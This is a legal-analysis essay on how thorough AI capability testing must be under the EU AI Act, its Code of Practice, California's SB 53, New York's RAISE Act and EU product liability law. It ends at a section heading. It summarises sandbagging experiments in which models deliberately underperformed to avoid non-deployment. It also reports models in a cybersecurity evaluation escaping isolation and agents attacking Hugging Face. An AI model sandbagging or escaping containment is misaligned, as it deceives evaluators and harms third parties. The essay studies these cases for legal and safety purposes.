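# "State of the art" and "best efforts" as legal duties in AI capability testing

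## Why the thoroughness of AI testing became a legal question

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network. A capability test gives the model a set of tasks and counts how many it solves. Developers commonly set a threshold score beforehand. They can release a model that scores below it with ordinary safeguards, but need to strengthen the safeguards or withhold the model if it scores above.

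For some years, each company decided for itself how thoroughly to test its AI models. Legislators have since introduced some requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to use evaluation methods "reflecting the state of the art", a legal reference to the current level of knowledge or technique. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and then follow that description. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) finds that regulators in both Europe and the United States treat evaluation as indispensable but leave its technical content to the industry. A developer may therefore know that it has to test without knowing how much testing is enough.

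A developer that misjudges how thoroughly it must test a model can now face regulatory action or a lawsuit. Since August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability (Riegler, Schwall et al., *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint centres on an incident in July, when about 700 AI agents (models that act through software tools with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, after models in a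 cybersecurity evaluation had got past the controls meant to isolate them.

Bonta's allegations concern how OpenAI contained its tests and what it told the public, so the court may never consider whether the tests were thorough. But he relies on public nuisance law and on a state law against "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Nobody wrote either with AI in mind, and a judge may have to decide what a word like "unfair" required of engineers running an experiment.

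### Weak model or weak test

A model may score low on a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Language models do not show everything they can do in reply to a plain question, and researchers call the technical work of bringing out the rest elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that lead the model to split a task into steps, give it a command line and internet access, or generate many answers and keep the best one. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that takes the model through repeated rounds of work, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. Another technique is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples. The effect can be large. Riegler and colleagues cite a set of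 89 tasks on which the same model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the software around it.

A score is therefore a fact about a model and a procedure together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives this a mathematical form. Take two hypotheses, that a model is dangerous and that it is acceptably safe. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one run of the testing procedure brings out the harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ the chance if it is safe. When *n* independent runs find nothing, a tester should multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

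[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

With a sharp procedure, where *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, a single clean run divides the odds of danger by nine. With a blunt one, where *q*₁ = 0.001 and *q*₀ = 0.0005, even 520 clean runs reduce the odds by only about 23%. Kaur chose these figures as illustrations, and real testers seldom know their own *q*₁. Still, the arithmetic is a problem for measuring diligence by prompts or hours, because the second tester worked far longer and learned very little.

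*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can establish a minimum for a model's ability but not a maximum unless the model cooperates, so more testing of the same kind cannot settle how capable a model is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion on practical grounds, finding that the tests then available could not rule out a given harmful ability.

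Under-elicitation is testing that reports less ability than a model has because the testers did not bring it out. They may have lacked time or money, not known of a method, or known of one and not used it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a published claim about ability describes only a testing configuration unless it explains how the ability was elicited. Developers know about this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The assessors gave that company half marks on this point because it had not shown that its efforts would match those of people who might misuse the model.

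Sandbagging also produces a low score, but in this case the model causes it by performing worse than it could in a way that misleads the testers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under other instructions. In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its scores fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

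Some definitions, such as the one in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), require that the model underperform intentionally. The first experiment does not fit such definitions well, because the model was following an order. A court examining the testers would probably care less about the model's motive than about whether they could have noticed the underperformance. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test for distinguishing sandbagging from real incompetence from behaviour alone. If such tests become reliable, a developer that skipped them will find it harder to argue that its model deceived it. Longer testing may not help, since according to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, pressing a concealing model harder does not expose it, though changing the evaluator can.

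### Conduct and result

If no test can prove that an ability is absent, a duty to test can hardly be a duty to be right. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct (which French lawyers call an *obligation de moyens*) from an obligation of result. The French scholar Demogue proposed the distinction in the early twentieth century, according to *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*. Medicine supplies the standard example. Éducaloi's *The Responsibility of Doctors for Mistakes* explains that a doctor in Quebec does not have to cure the patient but does have to operate on the correct leg. Treating the patient is an obligation of conduct, so a judge asks how a reasonably careful and skilled doctor would have behaved. Operating on the correct leg is an obligation of result, so choosing the wrong leg is a breach however careful the surgeon was. Lando (2004),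 in *Non-Performance (Breach) of Contracts*, explains that a doctor who has made the efforts due has performed, and the patient bears the risk of failure.

A contract does not always make clear whether a party must achieve a result or only make its best efforts. UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for commercial contracts, lists four factors to consider: how the contract expresses the duty, the price and other terms, the risk normally involved in reaching the result, and how far the other party can influence it. A builder who undertakes that the work "will be completed before 31 December" owes that result, while one who undertakes "to try" owes the effort. Where the wording is unclear, the degree of risk can determine which duty applies. For example, if 22% of past launches failed, a space agency that undertakes to put a satellite into orbit owes the diligence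 that such a launch requires "in view of the present state of technology", but does not guarantee success.

On this scheme, finding every dangerous ability in a new model looks like the satellite launch. Filing a test report by a set date is more like delivering steel, another of the institute's examples, where there is no special obstacle and the seller simply has to deliver. A contract or statute can contain both kinds of duty. UNIDROIT (2016) kept its earlier measure for the duty of effort, the efforts of "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances". A specialist must therefore do more than an amateur, but a judge has to work out afterwards what the specialist would have done.

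### Rule and standard

Whether the law should leave that much to a judge is a separate question. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content is set before people act, from a standard, whose content is set only afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 75 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

Montana tried a general standard instead of a numerical speed limit. State law required drivers to keep to a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road and the view ahead. In March 1996 a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new sports car for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, on a dry road with very little traffic, and gave him a ticket. When the judges asked the state's attorney general what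 speed would have been lawful there, he could not name one. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed provision as too vague, because drivers could not know in advance what speed was criminal and some 190 officers each had to decide for themselves. The top speed on the state's interstate highways then became 75 miles per hour by day and night, as Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reports.

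The case concerned criminal penalties for speed alone, so it did not reject standards in general. The Montana Supreme Court said expressly that the state could still punish reckless and careless driving, which are also standards. Rules, too, fit some conditions badly. A 75 mph limit is too high on ice and needlessly low on an empty road at noon.

### Precedent and analogy

Courts and regulators have been interpreting words like "reasonable", "best efforts" and "state of the art" for decades. How much those decisions count in a dispute over AI testing depends on whether they are precedents or only analogies, a distinction explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. A precedent governs a later case that is the same in all relevant respects, and a lower court in a common-law system, such as that of England or the United States, must follow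 a higher court's precedent even if it thinks the decision was wrong. An analogy needs only a similarity, which a judge weighs along with other considerations. Whether two things are similar depends on the issue, so knives are like guns if the issue is weapons and like teaspoons if it is cutlery.

A contract case about best efforts does not bind a court reading the AI Act. It can persuade the court if its reasoning carries over, but there is reason to doubt that it does. A distributor who promises its best efforts has negotiated that promise with the party who would sue over it, whereas the AI Act imposes duties on developers to protect strangers. Precedent has even less binding force in parts of the European Union. According to *Legal Reasoning*, French courts are never bound by precedent, and German law does not recognise precedents as a source of law independent of statute and custom.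 Nearly everything that product liability, safety law or contract law can contribute to AI testing is analogy, and its value depends on the reasoning behind it.

### An invented case

The facts below are invented. They describe no real company, and they are simple enough for each body of law to work on.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | A preprint, a paper released ahead of journal publication, describes a fine-tuning method for bringing out a model's hacking ability. |
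| March | A developer gives its team 15 business days to test a new model for help with cyberattacks. The team uses prompts and simple tools. The model solves 12 of 60 tasks. The developer's own alarm level is 30, and it releases the model. |
| Also by March | A rival company has a better method than the one in the preprint and keeps it secret. |
| July | Researchers publish a third method. |
| September | Outsiders test the released model again. It solves 36 tasks with the January method and 41 with the July method. |

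Another month of testing in the spring would have cost the developer $400,000.

The March test was a case of under-elicitation. The model that solved a fifth of the tasks in March could solve three fifths with a method already in print, and nothing in the facts points to sandbagging. Did the developer meet its duty? If it owed a result, plainly not. If it owed conduct, the answer depends on what a developer in its position had to know in March, how much it had to spend, and whether its own alarm level counts for or against it. There are at least eight ways to approach that:

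- Product liability law suggests the most demanding reading, on which "state of the art" means the most advanced knowledge that anyone could have found, whether or not the industry used it.
- A milder reading equates the phrase with what good practitioners already do.
- Data protection regulators have had to apply the same phrase to companies' security measures, and their decisions give it some practical content.
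- Contract law, with its promises of "best efforts" (in England "best endeavours"), would ask whether the team tried as hard as a party committed to finding the ability.
- British workplace safety law would have the testing go on until a further step cost grossly more than it was worth.
- In international law, states owe a duty of due diligence that rises with the danger and with current knowledge.
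- Consumer protection law starts from the developer's own public statements and holds it to the testing it said it would do.
- Finally, one can deny that open-ended words settle such a case at all until someone writes rules or an official body interprets them.

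## What the EU and California texts require of testers

### Article 55 and the status of the Code

The EU's binding provision on testing, Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, requires a company that provides a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The company must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

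The Act does not define "state of the art". A developer can argue that Article 55 refers to settled methods, because it calls for standardised protocols, and a protocol becomes standardised only after people have used it for a while and agreed on it. A regulator can point out that Article 8 requires high-risk AI systems (some of those used in hiring, for example) to meet their requirements in the light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", while Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged". The omission suggests that a method can count before the field has accepted it.

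The Code of Practice is far more detailed, but its chairs, independent experts appointed by the Commission, call it "a voluntary tool" in their statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. A provider that signs can rely on the Code to show that it meets Article 55, while one that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. A breach of the Code is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act, although a signatory that departs from the Code loses its easiest way to prove compliance.

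The penalties come from Article 101 of the Act, which allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. Even if the testing fell below the required level, the Commission must therefore show at least a lack of care before it can impose a fine. The AI Office's new powers of inspection allow the Commission to check a developer's account of the testing.

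### Three levels of method

The Code ranks methods at three levels. Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. State of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The third level is more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Many of the Code's duties require only "appropriate" measures, which can come from any level as long as they are suitable and necessary for the purpose. For model evaluations, however, signatories promise "at least" the state of the art.

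A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors test the same way, because it has promised to exceed their shared practice. The definition does not specify who judges where the forefront lies, how well established a method must be, or whether the method must be public.

Defining the state of the art as something beyond best practice also has an odd result. If every provider adopted the best method in existence, that method would become best practice, and the state of the art would have to be a better method, which might not exist. The drafters probably did not want each signatory to invent something. Under the recital on innovation, the Code should "encourage" providers to advance the state of the art, and "encourage" would be a strange word for a duty.

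Under Recital 1, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This exception makes sense for a model that is plainly too weak to pose the risk. If a model cannot write a short working program, testers don't need an expensive fine-tuning experiment to learn whether it can break into a power company. The exception is much harder to use for a strong model, because a low score on a simple test may reflect the limits of the test rather than those of the model. It is also hard to reconcile with the Code's operative measures, which require state-of-the-art evaluations without any "often" or "unless". In EU legislation, a recital can help to interpret an operative provision but cannot override it. If the AI Office reads the Code in the same way, the exception may have little effect.

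Under recital 3, the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the systemic risks. A developer could use this to justify lighter work on a minor risk, but would struggle to do so for cyberattacks, which are one of the four risks that every signatory must assess (the others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation). The recital does not mention the cost of testing. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler ways to comply, but large developers have no similar allowance for budget constraints.

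### What the testers have to do

Appendix 3.2 contains the main duty on elicitation. Signatories must "ensure" a level of elicitation that is at least state of the art, using techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The appendix gives more computing time per task, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as examples, so leaving one out is not automatically a breach. In the terms of the previous section, a signatory guarantees the quality of its procedure but not that the procedure will find everything, so it has still met its duty if a model hides an ability from the best test available.

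The same appendix sets two minimum requirements. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario, and they must match the way people are expected to use the model. For instance, if a developer plans to sell a model inside a coding tool with command-line access, testing it without a command line is not enough.

These floors are easier to apply than "state of the art" because an official only has to work out what a plausible attacker or customer could do, not where research stood. But signatories write the risk scenarios themselves, so a developer that imagines only amateur attackers lowers its own floor. The Code's part on protecting models from theft describes one kind of attacker in more detail, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. That description does not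 apply to elicitation, but the AI Office could fairly ask why people who would spend that much to steal a model would spend much less on getting it to work.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need relevant expertise, which a doctorate or three years' work in the field can indicate. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses to discuss hacking will score badly whatever its ability. They also need enough computing power, and engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. For most risks and kinds of test, the Code treats 20 business days or more as suitable. This figure is an example attached to a standard, not a rule, so a developer that allows only ten days would need to justify the shorter period, and even 25 days may not be enough.

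Signatories must normally also use independent external evaluators. They are exempt if the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must take the added uncertainty into account.

Two other measures affect how a developer can explain a bad result. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information that isn't specific to their own model, through means such as web searches and literature reviews, and to use it in designing their tests. A developer that missed a published method may therefore have to show that its search was adequate. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for uncertainties that include under-elicitation. The drafters evidently expected some tests to miss capabilities even when developers followed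 the Code.

If signatories rely on a best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method to show that they followed the Code, Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep a record of why they chose it. The AI Office can ask for this record. A reviewer who already knows how things turned out can then see the developer's reasoning at the time, which helps protect the developer if that reasoning was good.

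"Best efforts" has only a minor role here. Signatories promise to use their best efforts to gather information after release so they can forecast when their future models will reach a higher level of risk. They do not use the phrase for capability testing.

### California's SB 53

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, which SB 53 created, requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes its own approach to ten subjects. These include incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"; defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk; and using outside parties to assess such risks.

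The section sets no level of testing, and neither "state of the art" nor "best efforts" appears in it. The developer must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", but the section does not require it to meet them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explained to members before the vote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Earlier versions had gone further, requiring independent audits from 2030 and setting a maximum penalty of $10 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators also removed requirements to disclose testing.

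These framework duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also includes cyberattacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight", but not expert help for a human hacker.

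Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, with the results, no later than the release of a new model. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers must not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless statement is not protected. The exception covers only statements, so a developer cannot use it to excuse breaking a promise in its framework.

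The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Proposed changes and New York's RAISE Act

The July attack on Hugging Face triggered none of SB 53's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Several of the law's categories of reportable incident require death or bodily injury. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure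 to cover the attack a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

OpenAI's request would change when the law applies but not how thoroughly anyone has to test. Recommendations the state published later, in November, go further. Under them California, not the companies, would set baseline standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also notes two new laws that prepare for this. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

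On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would revise SB 53. It would place outside safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*) and lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU Act (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). AB 1 is still only a bill, and for now developers write their own frameworks. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California has yet to work out how detailed those frameworks must be.

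New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the same computing and revenue thresholds and a duty to publish a safety framework, but developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban would have given courts a general standard to apply to the release itself, but Bot Mutiny's account of the final law doesn't include it. Fines also fell from as much as $30 million for repeated violations to the $3 million reported in Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

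| | EU AI Act, with the Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Level of testing | State of the art; signatories also accept the two floors | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Developer publishes its own framework |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
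| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The invented case under these texts

Suppose the developer in the invented case has signed the Code and is large enough for SB 53 to apply. Under the Code, its biggest problem is that the team did no fine-tuning. In September, outside researchers used the January method to fine-tune the released model. Unless they had special access, attackers could have done the same. If a realistic risk scenario includes attackers who can follow a published paper, the March test did not meet the Code's first minimum requirement, regardless of what the state of the art was.

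The 15 business days are weaker evidence. The Code's example is 20, and the developer would need a reason for falling short, but five more days of prompting might have changed nothing. The safety margin is harder to assess. The model scored 18 tasks below the alarm level, but the January method added 24. Whether a margin of 18 was appropriate depends on what the developer knew about how much fine-tuning can add.

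The Code does not settle whether a two-month-old preprint belongs to "the forefront of relevant research". The definition does not exclude it, but a single untested paper may be wrong. Read literally, the forefront of technology could include the rival's secret method, although no other developer could have used it. If the July method materially improves evaluation, signatories must update their report to the AI Office within a reasonable time after learning of it. That duty applies whether or not the developer's work in March was good enough. If the developer had never signed the Code, it would not be bound by the floors or the 20-day example, and the argument would be about the wording of Article 55 alone.

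Under SB 53, the developer's own framework matters most. If the developer promised fine-tuning there, it broke the law by testing without it. If it promised only prompts and simple tools, with an alarm at 30 tasks, it did what it said. If the test concerned only help for human hackers, the risk may fall outside the statute's definition.

The developer could still be liable for what it published. A report that the model solved 12 of 60 tasks would be true, but a claim that the model posed no serious risk of carrying out cyberattacks by itself might be false. The developer would then need the good-faith exception, which would require it to show that the claim was reasonable as well as honest. A California court would have to decide how good a test must be before a developer can reasonably rely on it, although the legislature set no level of testing.

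## The view that it means the most advanced knowledge anyone could have found

The strictest meaning a court could give to "state of the art" comes from EU product liability law. If a defective product injures someone, its producer must pay compensation unless it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers call this exception the development risks defence, or sometimes the state-of-the-art defence. Showing that the producer was careful, or that its competitors did the same, is not enough. If Article 55 of the AI Act set the same standard, a developer would fail to meet it whenever someone had published a test that would have found more, even if no company had adopted that test.

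### Liability without fault

A claimant who sues for negligence must prove that the producer was careless. Under strict liability, the claimant only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, so a producer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

The EU introduced strict liability for products in 1985, with Directive 85/374. Discussions had begun around 1970 because thalidomide, a drug prescribed for nausea in pregnancy, had caused malformations in about 4,000 babies in Germany. Injured consumers often got nothing because they could not prove what a producer had done wrong. Legislators reasoned that modern production carries some risk however careful everyone is, and that the injured person should not bear all of it.

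Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces the disagreement over harm that nobody could have foreseen. The Commission's 1976 proposal made producers liable even for defects that science could not yet detect, and in 1979 the European Parliament proposed exempting producers from liability for such defects. The final text was a compromise that gave producers the defence but let each member state remove it. Luxembourg and Finland did so, and Spain did so for medicines and food.

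### Whose knowledge counts

The leading case is *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95, in which the Commission challenged the wording of Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 before the European Court of Justice. The Act gave a producer a defence if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission argued that these words turned strict liability back into negligence, because a producer could escape liability by taking its industry's usual precautions. The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would read the Act that way, and the Act itself required them to follow the Directive. To reach that result, however, the judges had to explain what the Directive meant, and they read it strictly.

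They held that the defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge". What the particular producer knew or could have known does not matter, because a court presumes that the producer was informed. The practices and safety standards of the producer's own industry do not set a limit either, so a toy maker may have to know what chemists know.

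The judges added one qualification, that the knowledge must have been "accessible" when the producer put the product into circulation. They did not define "accessible" and left national courts to resolve difficulties in interpreting it.

Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court before it ruled, had compared two hypothetical studies. In the first, an American university researcher publishes in an international English-language journal, and producers elsewhere soon hear of it. In the second, an academic in Manchuria publishes similar research in Chinese, in a local journal that never leaves the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to hold a European producer liable for missing the second study. But he argued that once a single researcher has warned of a danger, the risk is no longer unforeseeable, even if every other expert disagrees.

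His example concerned an obscure journal. Mr Justice Burton extended the point to research that a company keeps to itself four years later, in the Queen's Bench Division's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). He found the Manchurian example unhelpful and suggested that courts should instead treat any unpublished research kept inside a company's own laboratory as inaccessible. His suggestion was not necessary to decide the case, so it is not binding.

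It is harder now than it was in 1997 to argue that research was inaccessible because it appeared in a remote journal. Mondaq's *Article 7(e) of the Product Liability Directive* points out that anyone can find a Chinese paper in seconds and read it through an online translator. The volume of research is a harder problem. A search for measles and encephalitis that returned a few hundred papers in 2000 later returned tens of thousands, many of them without rigorous peer review. AI research has the same problem because so much of it appears as preprints. A developer could argue that one paper among thousands was not practically accessible, but a company that sells language models would have some difficulty explaining why it could not use them to search the literature.

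### A risk known in general

The court in C-300/95 decided which knowledge counts, but it left open whether a producer must have been able to discover that products of this kind can have the defect or that the particular product has it. The decision in the blood case depended on the answer.

The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Blood services had known since the 1970s that a small share of donated blood, between 1% and 3% in Britain, carried this kind of hepatitis, but for much of the period they could not tell which bags were infected. The National Blood Authority argued that the defence should protect it because science did not yet allow anyone to find the virus in an individual bag.

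Burton disagreed. In the extracts in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, he reasons that once accessible information shows that a defect exists, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk. The defence covers only unknown risks, and a risk is still known even if nobody can find the defect in a particular product. Burton applied this even though the authority had to supply blood to hospitals and could not withdraw it from sale.

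He also found that, if he was wrong and the individual bag was what mattered, the virus became discoverable from 1 March 1990, by which time a test existed. Britain did not begin screening until September 1991. The eighteen months spent organising, funding and evaluating the test would not have given the authority a defence, because the defence depends on what science makes possible, not on how quickly an institution can adopt it.

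Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001) records that the government decided not to appeal, so the ruling remains that of a single trial judge. But Germany's Federal Supreme Court had reached a similar result in 1995. A mineral water bottle had exploded because of a hairline crack, although the bottler inspected its bottles seven times using the latest technology. The German judges held that consumers expect a bottle to have no such crack, whether or not anyone can detect it, and rejected the defence. Some lawyers understood them to mean that one-off manufacturing faults can never qualify for the defence, but Burton thought such a fault can qualify once, before anyone knows that the problem exists.

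In 1999 the County Court of Amsterdam was more generous to the producer. A patient named Scholten had received blood infected with HIV. The blood bank had screened the donation, but the donor had caught the virus so recently that the test could not detect it. The court found the blood defective because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV, but the claim failed because of the development risks defence. This is hard to reconcile with Burton's rule, because the blood bank knew about the gap in its test and had estimated the chance of infection at one in a million. The result makes more sense if the producer only has to show that nobody could have found the virus in that particular donation.

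### Is under-elicitation a known risk?

A developer that releases a model after a weak test seems to be in a similar position to the blood service. It knows that tests miss abilities in some models and cannot tell whether this model is one of them, but it supplies the model anyway. The industry knows about the problem, since both companies' safety frameworks and the Code of Practice address it. If Burton's rule applies, a developer could not use the defence, however good its test was.

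That argument goes too far. The blood service knew what the defect was, a virus that caused hepatitis. A producer who knows only that its test may have missed something knows about a limit of the test, and every test of every product has that limit. Drug companies, for example, have long known that a trial can miss a side effect. If such general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, no producer could ever use it, and the legislators who fought over it for years would have achieved nothing.

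The products also differ, because an infected bag of blood was unlike the other 99, while every copy of a model is the same. The closest equivalent to the blood supply is a series of models. The analogy is good if earlier models turned out to have hacking abilities that prompting missed and fine-tuning revealed, because the developer of the next model then knows what kind of defect to expect and lacks only confirmation that the model has it. The analogy is poor for an ability that nobody has yet seen in any model, and the developer should then be able to argue that the risk was still unknown.

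A court would first have to find that the hidden ability was a defect. Burton accepted that a knife is not defective merely because it cuts. A developer could say the same of hacking skill, which is useful to people who defend networks. But Burton thought the public could not accept a danger it did not know about, and doctors' private knowledge of hepatitis did not count. A developer that releases a model as low-risk because it scored poorly on a test can hardly claim that the public accepted the risk.

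### The 2024 Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 Directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). It expressly includes software as a product, which scholars had long debated under the old Directive. The recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the version finalised that September, add that this covers AI systems accessed through the cloud and that courts should treat an AI provider as a manufacturer.

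Article 11 keeps the defence. A producer escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The word "objective" comes from C-300/95. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but this is now easier. A court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test records, and must presume a defect if the producer refuses. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

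The biggest change is the period for which a court assesses the state of knowledge. Under the 1985 text, this was the day the producer put the product into circulation. Article 11 adds "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and this control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, that probably means until the developer retires it.

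A developer might argue that the word "or" lets it choose which moment counts, so that it has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect on the day of release. That reading would make the added words nearly useless to an injured person. A recital in the Commission's 2022 proposal referred only to the state of knowledge "while the product was within their control", which suggests that the producer has to show the defect was undiscoverable throughout that period. No court has settled the point yet.

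Member states can still withhold the defence. Under Article 18, a state may keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It may also introduce a new one, but only if the exclusion is limited to specific categories of products, justified by the public interest, and proportionate. A state could therefore try to make AI developers liable for undiscoverable dangers, but it would first have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

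Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used professionally. If a cyberattack destroyed a power company's control systems, the company would have to sue under some other law.

### Whether software makers should have the defence

Izquierdo Grau argued in 2024 that the defence fits digital products badly and should be limited to medicines and food. Makers of AI know that their products can behave unpredictably, so in his view they cannot call that an unknown risk. They can also update a product after selling it, so they can deal with new dangers as these emerge. The EU is building a database of known vulnerabilities, and he finds it hard to think of a security flaw that nobody could have detected.

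His point about unpredictability has the same weakness as the claim that under-elicitation is a known risk, because it treats knowing that something may go wrong as knowing about the particular problem. Updates also help only once somebody has found the problem. He was writing about the 2022 proposal, which he took to rule out the defence while software remained under its maker's control, and the final text does not go that far. If he is right that software makers could almost never meet the test, keeping the defence does victims little harm beyond making their lawsuits longer.

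The usual reply is that removing the defence would deter innovation. A company can insure against a danger it can describe, but one nobody has thought of is hard to price, so some companies may not launch the product. Burton thought the defence was meant to prevent this. When the Commission consulted the public before its proposal, most respondents opposed deleting the defence, including, according to Izquierdo Grau, most of the consumer organisations. That is surprising if the defence does victims much harm. But Germany has excluded the defence for pharmaceuticals and still has a large drug industry, so the deterrent effect is probably not overwhelming.

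### From a defence to a duty

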